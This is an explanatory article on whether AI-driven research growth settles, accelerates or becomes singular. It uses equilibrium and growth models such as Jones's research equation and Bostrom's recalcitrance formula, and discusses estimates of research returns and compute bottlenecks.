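# Does AI capability growth settle or run away? Equilibrium models and what they miss

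## What does it mean for capability growth to settle or run away?

AI systems now help build their successors by writing code, running experiments and tuning training procedures. A better system can do more of this work. Better systems also earn more, which pays for more computing power ("compute") to train the next system. Economists and AI researchers model this as a feedback loop and ask whether, without outside input, capability levels off, grows at a steady rate, or grows faster and faster.

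In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reject that certainty. Even if machines did all of the research, progress might still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last, or if some scarce input limited the pace of research. The outcome depends on how strong these obstacles are relative to the gains from self-improvement, and comparing them takes a little mathematics.

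### Reading the equation

The simplest models fit on one line:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here A is a measure of how good AI is, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and f gives that speed at each level of A. In many of the models, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training time needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by that measure. Inputs that change for outside reasons, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed for now.

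The equation is easiest to read as a graph, with A along the bottom and speed up the side. The value of A rises where the curve is above zero, falls where it is below zero, and stays constant where it crosses zero. LibreTexts' *Fixed Points and Stability*, a university mathematics text, calls that constant value a fixed point or equilibrium point. A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die away and unstable if they grow.

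The slope of f at the crossing determines which happens. If something nudges A slightly above the fixed point, its speed there is roughly the slope times the size of the nudge. A therefore falls back if the slope is negative and moves further away if it is positive. A nudge of size e becomes e × exp(slope × time) while it stays small.

Logistic growth is the standard example:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

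The right-hand side is zero at A = 0 and at A = K. At zero the slope is k, which is positive, so A grows from any small positive value. At K the slope is −k, so A returns to K after a disturbance in either direction. Between the two points, A follows an S-curve. When A is one per cent of K, it grows at 99 per cent of the rate k, so measurements from that stretch look exponential. When A reaches half of K, the growth rate has fallen to half of k. An observer with only early measurements would have great trouble estimating K, or even telling that growth had a limit.

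Exponential growth, dA/dt = kA with k positive, does not settle. Its only equilibrium is zero, which is unstable, according to Harvard's *Stability of autonomous systems*.

### Diminishing returns do not make a plateau

A common argument runs that AI research is getting harder, so progress must level off. The conclusion does not follow. Take

dA/dt = kA^0.8

Doubling A raises the speed by only about 74 per cent, so returns diminish. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5. Growth begins at a rate of 100 per cent a year. After 5 years A is 32 and the rate is 50 per cent; after 20 years A is 3,125 and the rate is 20 per cent; after 45 years A is 100,000 and the rate is 10 per cent. The first doubling takes about nine months, and the doubling that starts from 100,000 takes more than seven years. Although the percentage growth rate falls steadily, A rises by a larger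 amount each year, growing roughly as t^5, and eventually passes any fixed level.

Even with harsher diminishing returns, A plateaus only if f falls to zero at some finite A. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) tabulates a range of cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the speed is proportional to 1/A, so that doubling A halves the speed, A grows as the square root of time. If the speed shrinks exponentially as A rises, A grows as the logarithm of time, which is very slow but has no upper limit.

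A ceiling can make growth settle, as K does in the logistic equation. Ord lists several possible ceilings of very different heights. The highest applies even to an ideal reasoner, which could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The lower ones are the best that one solar system's resources could support, the best silicon chip, the best neural network, and whatever the available training data can teach. An explosion might also stall earlier because of limitations in the AI that started it. The important dispute is over whether the lowest ceiling is just above present systems or many orders of magnitude higher, since almost nobody disputes that some ceiling exists.

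The other route to a plateau is a force that undoes progress. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a model of a whole economy, where some existing knowledge becomes obsolete each period and new ideas have to replace it before the stock can grow. Adding a loss of 10 per cent a year to the example above gives dA/dt = A^0.8 − 0.1A. The speed reaches zero at A = 100,000, where gains and losses cancel. The slope there is −0.02, so the level is stable, though a disturbance takes about 35 years to shrink by half.

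AI research has no obvious equivalent. Chips wear out and go out of date, but a good training method still works after someone finds a better one. A plateau in algorithmic efficiency would more plausibly come from a limit on how efficient algorithms can get.

### Types of growth

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. For example, if one per cent more researchers make half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the growth exponent p is the elasticity of the speed of improvement, dA/dt, with respect to the current level, A. As A rises, its percentage growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the last case self-sustaining acceleration when outside inputs are constant.

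| Type of growth | Example of f(A) | Path of A over time | Growth rate (dA/dt divided by A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | k | t | Falls towards zero |
| Power-law | kA^0.8 | t^5 | Falls towards zero |
| Exponential | kA | e^(kt) | Constant |
| Super-exponential without a singularity | kA log A | e^(e^(kt)) | Rises without limit, but is finite at every date |
| Singular | kA^2 | 1/(T − t) | Becomes infinite at date T |

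Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, which requires f(A)/A to grow without bound. Singular growth is the extreme case, in which A becomes infinite at a finite date T. Ord tests for it by adding up the time each gain takes. With f(A) = A^2, starting from 1, the first doubling takes half a year, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year. With f(A) = A, every doubling takes the same time, so the sum is infinite. With f(A) = A log A, the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but their sum is still infinite. Capability would then accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any finite date. Both singular and non-singular super-exponential growth also need f to stay positive at every level above the start, because capability cannot grow past a fixed point.

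Models that use only powers of A miss the middle case, because in these models every exponent above 1 produces a singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if A grows at a rate of at least kA^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than time A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting level. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model must stop applying before that date, but it may still describe a long stretch of the growth leading up to it.

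Small differences in p have little effect at first but an enormous effect later. Three processes that start at A = 1 with k = 1 and exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 reach 2.59, 2.72 and 2.87 after one year, too close to distinguish if measurements have a ten per cent error. After nine years they reach about 600, 8,100 and 10 billion, and the third becomes infinite at year ten. Ord adds a more basic difficulty, which is that whether growth is singular depends on f at all levels up to infinity. Measurements over a finite range therefore can't show whether growth is singular without a strong assumption about the shape of f. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it.

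### Three things called equilibrium

Economists and mathematicians use "equilibrium" for at least three different conditions, so an argument about whether AI progress is "in equilibrium" can go wrong just because people mean different things by the word.

The first is a constant level, the fixed point described above. Any technology that is still improving is out of equilibrium in this sense.

The second is a constant growth rate. On a balanced growth path, each quantity in the model grows by its own fixed percentage every period. With outside inputs fixed, this happens only when p is exactly 1. If an outside input grows, p no longer has to be exactly 1. For instance, replacing k in the earlier example with a research input E that rises by 10 per cent a year gives dA/dt = E × A^0.8. Growth in E raises the growth rate of A by 10 per cent a year, while the rising difficulty of research lowers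 it by a percentage equal to a fifth of A's current growth rate. The two effects cancel when A grows at 50 per cent a year. Above 50 per cent the growth rate falls, and below it the growth rate rises, so the growth rate has a stable fixed point even though the level of A does not.

Growth theorists generally use the same method, dividing each variable by its own trend and looking for a fixed point in the result. Lecture notes from the University of Copenhagen do this for the Solow model, the textbook account of growth through saving. In that model, capital per unit of effective labour stops changing when investment just covers depreciation and the growth of the labour force and its technology, while total output keeps rising.

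Out of equilibrium now means that the growth rate itself is changing. If a company doubles E overnight, growth in A jumps from 50 to 100 per cent and then slides back towards 50. A stays permanently higher than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged. On the balanced path, A grows five times as fast as E, and that ratio is the long-run return to research. Just after the jump the ratio is ten, so a measurement taken during the slide overstates the return. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to AI research from such a ratio of growth rates, and they warn that the method may fail if AI's contribution to its own development pushes progress off the balanced path.

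A balanced growth path can also be unstable. Le Van and colleagues find that if existing knowledge makes new ideas hard enough to find, and old knowledge keeps going out of date, the stock of knowledge can repeatedly overshoot its trend and fall below it, without any outside shock. They describe the parameter values for their more complex paths as a theoretical stress test, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

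The third condition concerns people's decisions. A market is in equilibrium when no firm or investor could gain by spending differently. In a University of Copenhagen (2016) teaching note on research-driven growth, this condition is "no pure profits in R&D", meaning that the value of the new ideas equals the wages of the researchers who produce them. If research paid better than that, more firms would enter until it no longer did. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model of AI in research, has a similar entry condition. Automation disturbs it by speeding up discovery and lowering the cost of research, which draws firms in.

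Out of equilibrium here means that someone is missing out on profit or wasting money, perhaps because investors expect too little or too much of AI. Disequilibrium also affects measurement. Cunningham and colleagues infer how much each research input contributes from its share of spending, which is exact only if companies minimise their costs. If they don't, the shares still reflect what the companies believe about each input, but those beliefs may be wrong.

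None of the three conditions implies the others. The market could be in perfect equilibrium while capability accelerates without limit, if investors correctly foresee the explosion. Capability could also plateau while companies, expecting growth to resume, spend heavily on data centres that will never earn back their cost. The Copenhagen note on research derives the market condition first and then adds balanced growth as a further assumption.

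### The answer depends on the measure

All of this assumes that AI capability can be measured by a number, A. But it isn't clear that capability has a natural zero, or that doubling it means anything, as both are true of length. Some of the categories in the table also change when the scale does.

Ord uses chess as an example. Chess programs have gained Elo points, the usual measure of a player's strength, at a roughly constant pace, which looks like linear growth. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by about a third every year, which is exponential growth. Both scales describe the same games, and it is hard to say which is the right one.

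The same relabelling works further up the table. If A follows the double exponential that comes from f(A) = A log A, then log A grows exponentially and log log A grows linearly.

Measuring the square of A instead of A is a milder change of scale. It moves the exponent closer to 1 but keeps it on the same side, so 0.8 becomes 0.9 and 1.2 becomes 1.1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the level of AI technology "has no natural units", so he uses ratios of elasticities, which this kind of rescaling does not change.

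Whether growth counts as a singularity depends less on the choice of measure than the other categories do. If A goes to infinity at date T, so does log A, and Ord shows that any two measures that are unbounded together agree on whether growth is singular. Jafari and colleagues make a related claim for changes of unit and zero point, which is right for singularities. But they are wrong to claim that the measured elasticity is also unaffected by rescaling the losses from which they build their index. Rescaling a loss can shift the whole index by a constant, which changes the elasticity. If A grows exponentially at 200 per cent a year, then A + 0.5 has an elasticity above 1 at every level, because its growth rate keeps rising towards 200 per cent. This doesn't mean growth is running away, since only the zero point of the scale has changed. Tadepalli's definition of an explosion excludes this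 case because it requires the growth rate to keep rising in proportion as A rises, so a rate that approaches a constant does not count.

Two measures of AI capability recur in this literature. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50 per cent probability.

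Cunningham and colleagues use the first and have to choose a scale for it. They define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI. On that scale, a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. If they had used the index itself, at a value of 150, the same evidence would have given about 0.04 per cent. Neither figure means much alone, because each depends on the scale. The choice of scale does not affect their test for acceleration, because the test multiplies this figure by the response of research effort to capability, which changes by the same factor in the opposite direction.

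The time horizon has a different weakness. It can grow without limit, while reliability on a given task can't exceed 100 per cent. Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before something goes wrong. Suppose for simplicity that a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate while it works. At 0.1 errors an hour, it finishes a one-hour task about 90 per cent of the time, and its 50 per cent horizon is 7 hours. At 0.01 errors an hour, the figures are 99 per cent and 69 hours, and at 0.001 errors an hour, they are 99.9 per cent and 693 hours. If the error rate falls linearly from 0.1 to zero at date T, the horizon grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), the singular path in the last row of the table, while reliability on the one-hour task rises only from about 90 per cent to 100.

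Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured and disappears under another measure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, however long they are. A system with an infinite time horizon could still be poor at learning from experience or producing original ideas, and another system could still be far more capable than the first on harder problems of the same kind.

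## When does AI-assisted research speed itself up, and when does it lose speed?

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

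The last step of Good's argument needs a premise that he did not state. Suppose that a machine with capability 1 designs a successor with capability 1.5, which designs one with 1.75, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, yet none ever reaches 2. Or suppose that every gain is the same size but takes twice as long to find as the one before. Progress then never stops, but it soon becomes too slow to notice. An explosion requires each improvement to add enough research ability to outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one. That may be true of AI research, but it doesn't follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine or from full automation, although Cunningham and colleagues point out that some writers treat automation as sufficient.

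### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), made the missing premise explicit with a formula:

speed of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled work that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the work needed for each additional unit of intelligence. The system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Early on, people supply nearly all the work. Once the system does nearly all of it, optimisation power is proportional to the system's own intelligence, and growth depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. If it falls in inverse proportion, the growth rate is proportional to the square of intelligence, which produces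 a singularity, meaning that intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving a system) starts with a fixed team whose system doubles in capability at regular intervals. The same amount of work produces larger and larger gains, so recalcitrance must be falling. If the system then takes over the team's job, its growth changes from exponential to singular (reaching infinity in finite time), even though research has become no easier than the old trend implied.

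The argument's weak point is its assumption that the team stays fixed. Bostrom's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but he concedes that the resources going into chip development have grown too. If effort grew along with the results, recalcitrance may not have fallen at all, so we can't infer much from steady progress without knowing how much effort produced it.

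### The threshold

The economist Charles Jones (1995) built a model of research that keeps the two apart:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce raises the speed of progress by only about 52 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes".

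The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate proportional to L^λ / A^β, so any positive β slows growth when the number of researchers is fixed. If β is 0.5, for example, doubling A cuts the growth rate by about 29 per cent. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to exponential growth in the population, and with it the supply of researchers.

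Bostrom's formula is the case where λ is 1, but his terms are easy to confuse with the economists'. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the work needed to raise A by one unit falls as A rises, which Bostrom would call falling recalcitrance. The work needed to raise A by one per cent still goes up, because one per cent of a larger A is a larger gain, and this is what economists mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find.

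Now let AI do all the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how recent models make this change. The total amount of AI labour is the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by the AI's efficiency, A. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work. Replacing L with C × A gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this is dA/dt = kA^p, with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 if λ > β, which for positive β is equivalent to the return to research, λ/β, being above 1.

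At the threshold, doubling the AI workforce provides just enough labour to keep the growth rate constant. Each doubling of A doubles that workforce but makes further research harder, so keeping the growth rate constant takes 2^(β/λ) times as much labour. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, it takes 1.78 times as much, so a doubled workforce speeds growth up. If β is 0.8 instead, it takes 2.52 times as much, so growth slows even though the workforce has doubled.

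Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would triple it every year if the rate stayed constant. The table compares these two cases with the borderline one.

| λ | β | λ/β | p | A after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 13 | 41 | 160 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 243 | 6,561 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 55 | 2,900 | 1.5 billion |

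The two rows start out similar, with the first doubling taking about eight months in the top row and about seven in the bottom. After that, each doubling in the top row takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, while each in the bottom row takes about 7 per cent less time. For the bottom row, the formula from Jafari and colleagues gives a singularity after 1/(1.1 × 0.1), or about 9, years.

Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β, which is the return to research, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. Growth can therefore accelerate slowly even when the return to research is high. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the return is 2, far above the threshold, but p is only 1.05 and the singularity arrives after 18 years instead of 9.

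Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is at the other extreme, with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 0. A constant number of human researchers then produces steady exponential growth. If AI replaces them, p becomes 2, and growth from the same starting rate reaches the singularity after about 11 months. This is the same case as Bostrom's fixed team.

### Adding up the paths

The threshold of one depends on AI labour rising in exact proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general test that does not require this proportionality, or even constant exponents.

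They draw the research process as a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it influences. Each arrow's strength is an elasticity, and a path's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. The test adds up the strengths of all paths from A back to dA/dt. This sum serves as the growth exponent p, so the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is again one.

In Jones's original model, the only path is the direct effect of existing knowledge on the search for new knowledge, which has strength 1 − β. AI adds a second path, from efficiency to capability to research effort to progress. As an invented example, suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, that 1 per cent more capability raises research effort by 0.25 per cent, and that λ is 0.6. The strength of the second path is then 2 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. If β is 0.5, the direct path adds 0.5,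 and the total of 0.8 is below the threshold.

In the table, these same values of λ and β produced a singularity after 9 years. Here, though, a one per cent rise in efficiency adds only half a per cent to research effort, perhaps because people still do much of the work. If it added a full one per cent, the total would be 1.1, as before. So growth can slow down while AI is only assisting and speed up once AI has taken over the work, even if λ and β never change.

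The response could also be larger than one for one. Ord objects that the equation with L = C × A describes an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, but not in intelligence. Each doubling of A provides twice as many AI researchers, but they are no cleverer than before. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because at every stage the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and the best strategy is presumably to improve both efficiency and intelligence.

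The objection matters most when λ/β is below one. If λ/β is 0.75, growth would accelerate if each one per cent rise in efficiency raised research effort by more than 1.33 per cent. Better AI researchers might raise it that much, even if more copies of the same researcher did not. How much more a cleverer AI researcher contributes is poorly understood, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues prefer to measure the overall response instead of deriving it from a formula.

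However, the model is a lower bound only in some respects. If another input ran short, the response could fall well below one for one, no matter how many AI researchers there were. Efficiency could also keep accelerating while capability did not. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would happen if capability approached a hard ceiling, because each efficiency gain would then add less capability.

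### Between exponential growth and a singularity

A steadily growing human workforce pulls the growth rate back to a balanced path, but nothing does so when AI does the research with fixed compute. The growth rate then depends on λ, which describes how well researchers work side by side, and β, which describes how the difficulty of research changes over time. Each gain raises the growth rate if λ is even slightly larger than β, which brings the next gain sooner, and lowers it if λ is slightly smaller. Growth is exponential only if λ and β are exactly equal, a condition economists call a knife-edge. There is no obvious reason for them to be equal, since they describe different things.

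When λ is close to β, though, it can take a long time to tell whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. If λ exceeds β by 0.01 and A initially triples each year, the growth rate is only about 12 per cent higher after ten years, and the singularity comes 91 years after the start.

Ord's other objection is that the knife-edge is partly a product of the equation, because powers of A leave out growth that is faster than exponential but never singular. For a general function, dA/dt = f(A), his test of adding up the time that each gain takes becomes an integral. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time is

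T = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

If f stays positive, a singularity occurs when the integral of 1/f(A), taken to infinity, is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A log A, the integral up to a given level grows as log log A, which is extremely slow but has no limit, so there is no singularity. For f(A) = A (log A)², the integral is finite, so a singularity occurs.

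Growth of the form A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learned a little from one another's work. Ord admits that the range of such functions is narrow, and that a modest amount of fishing out (ideas getting harder to find) or stepping on toes (researchers duplicating work) would push growth out of that range. He thinks sub-singular growth becomes much more likely once a model includes the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

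Growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that always stays finite can look identical at a given moment. If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, the elasticity of that rate is 1 + 1/log A. This is above one at every A greater than 1, so the growth always passes the test for self-sustaining acceleration. When A is about 22,000, the elasticity is 1.1, the same as for A^1.1. Suppose both processes start there, at a proportional growth rate that would triple A in a year if held constant. After five years, the power law has multiplied A by about 2,900 and the logarithmic version by about 1,500. After nine years and a month, the power law reaches infinity. The logarithmic version is still finite, but it has multiplied A by 29 million, so the distinction would reassure few people living through it.

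### What past research suggests about λ/β

Estimating the return to research requires data on how fast a technology improved and how fast the research effort behind it grew. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain the return in terms of doublings. If doubling the number of researchers eventually doubles software efficiency, the return is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, the return is 2.

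The best-known estimate, for the whole US economy, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). They measured output as total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They measured research effort as investment in intellectual property divided by an estimate of researchers' wages. Assuming that λ is 1, they found a β of about 3.1, which makes the return to research about 0.32.

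Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used the same data, which run from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 0.27. They then fitted a version of Jones's equation with random shocks, without fixing λ in advance. The best fit had a λ of 1.33, a β of 5.42 and a return of about 0.25. Among the repeated fits in which research had a positive effect, the standard error of the return was 0.056.

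The three figures suggest that ideas have been getting harder to find across the economy. All three are far below one, but this does not show that AI research would lose speed. The threshold of one applies when a one per cent improvement in the technology adds one per cent to research effort, and a one per cent rise in US productivity has no such effect on the number of researchers.

Software is a closer comparison. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the returns to software research and argued that they could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work, along with the survey by Erdil and colleagues, as evidence that historical software progress does not sustain its own acceleration. The two claims are compatible because the condition for acceleration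 depends on who does the research. With a fixed human workforce, growth accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that research gets easier as it advances. With AI doing the work, λ only has to exceed β. For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues use a return of about 1 in their rough 2026 calibration, which is on the borderline for acceleration.

The software estimates are also not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden (2025) state in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Agreement between the two papers therefore adds little evidence.

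### Why the estimates are uncertain

Even with good data, λ and β are hard to estimate separately. If technology and research effort both grow exponentially, the data show only the ratio of their growth rates, so a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 fits exactly as well as a λ of 0.12 with a β of 0.1. In the US data, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers is 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of observations are worth only about three for separating the two exponents. Historical data could therefore show that AI research will accelerate without showing whether the acceleration will take years or decades.

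A more serious problem is that the US data provide only weak evidence that research effort matters. In 6 of the 100 repeated fits, more research appeared to reduce progress, and a standard statistical test could not rule out that λ is zero (p = 0.13). Since hardly anyone believes that research has no effect on technology, the more likely explanation is that research effort was measured poorly, which would make the estimated return unreliable too.

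Choosing a better measure of research effort is difficult. For a chess program, the relevant effort might be the people working on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts so small. Suppose that the program's efficiency grows by 50 per cent a year, the narrow group by 60 per cent and the broad group by 40 per cent. The return is 0.83 using the narrow group and 1.25 using the broad one, so the choice of group determines whether the return is above the threshold. Bloom and colleagues left the falling price of light out of their study because of this problem. They could not work out how to count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it.

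Output is no easier to measure. One study of Chinese productivity after 1978 found growth of 3.6 per cent a year, while another data source implied growth close to zero, largely because their estimates of China's output in 1978 differed. Software efficiency is also hard to measure, because a new method may save a lot of compute on large problems and very little on small ones, or help with one benchmark and not another. Researchers can track the compute needed to reach a fixed score on one benchmark, or fit a model that averages over many systems, but Erdil and colleagues consider neither approach completely satisfactory.

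The choice of statistical method also matters. Away from a balanced growth path, dividing growth rates is least reliable when λ is small. Regression works only if the technology improves in every period, so it can't be used for US productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983. More complex models allow for setbacks and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the chess program Stockfish adopted neural networks, but their estimates of λ and β depend substantially on the kind of randomness the modeller assumes.

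Ho and Whitfill think experts still disagree mainly because of this lack of strong evidence. For AI, leaving out compute is an especially serious omission. Software researchers have had more and more compute for their experiments, so if a study counts only people, its estimate of their contribution includes the contribution of the extra compute. The estimated return then applies to researchers whose computing budgets keep growing, whereas the threshold of λ/β = 1 applies when AI labour multiplies while compute stays fixed.

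## Can scarce compute, data or human judgement hold the loop back?

AI research uses computing power in two ways. Inference compute runs the AI systems that propose ideas and write code, so it works like labour. Experimental compute trains and tests the models built on those ideas. Better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the chips it has, but it adds no chips for their experiments. A lab with a million AI researchers and enough compute to test a hundred ideas a week might not progress much faster than a lab with a thousand researchers and the same experimental compute.

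### How well labour can replace compute

How much the extra researchers help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes one per cent cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is zero, the lab needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a driver for each car. The larger σ is, the more easily either can replace the other.

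The standard formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, in which σ is the same for every mix of inputs:

R = (½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, E is experimental compute, L is research labour (human and AI), and the halves give the two inputs equal weight. Suppose E stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to R = 2/(1 + 1/L), so research effort rises from 1 to 1.98. If σ is 2, it becomes R = (½ + ½√L)², and research effort rises to about 30. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is √(E × L).

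| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

Any σ below 1 caps research effort, however many researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for accelerating growth when AI can do all the research labour and compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, λ times the weight on labour must exceed β, so with equal weights λ must be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative. With a negative β, even a fixed team of humans would set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

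These are long-run conditions, and a lab may be unable to tell early on which one applies to it. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 as before, and equal weights, one per cent more labour initially adds half a per cent to research effort whatever σ is. The growth exponent p is therefore 0.8, as in the earlier example of AI that only assists, and growth is slowing. If σ is 2, labour matters more as it becomes abundant, and p passes 1 once labour has grown 25-fold. If σ is 0.5, extra labour soon adds almost nothing, and p falls to 0.51 once labour has grown 100-fold.

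### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to the separate tasks that make up research. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a day, and AI becomes able to do nine of them instantly. The project now takes one day. Making the AI better at those nine steps would save no more time, but automating half of the remaining step would cut the project to half a day.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), both for the production of goods and for research. Charles Jones, whose 1995 model appears above, returns to it in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he calls the slow tasks weak links. When tasks are complements, a task that becomes very cheap no longer limits output, and the tasks hardest to automate determine how fast output grows. Their share of total cost also rises, even if they were once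 a small part of the work.

Growth can still accelerate despite weak links, because AI can keep taking over tasks. Tadepalli builds this into his model, in which tasks are complements and the share that only humans can do shrinks by μ per cent for each one per cent rise in technology. In the simplest version, every task is needed in a fixed proportion and automated tasks take no time, so research effort is inversely proportional to the human-only share. If that share halves whenever technology doubles (μ = 1), effort doubles with technology, just as it would with a fully automated workforce. If the share gets stuck at one per cent, effort can never exceed 100 times its original level. The model covers only AI thinking replacing human thinking, and Tadepalli warns that it can't show when a shortage of experimental or training compute would stop an explosion.

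### What the labs' spending shows

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs' response can be used to estimate σ. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations on four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They estimated each lab's headcount, average pay and training compute, and the rental price of the chips it was probably using. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in the price of labour relative to compute. With both on logarithmic scales, the slope is the estimate of σ.

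Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make the two strong substitutes. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so research may depend on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

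Controlling for the size of training runs changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This is some reason to prefer the version with large experiments, but it depends more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

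The assumed ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. An error in the ratio that was the same every year would not bias the estimates of σ, because the regression's constant term would absorb it, but a drift in the ratio over the decade would bias both estimates.

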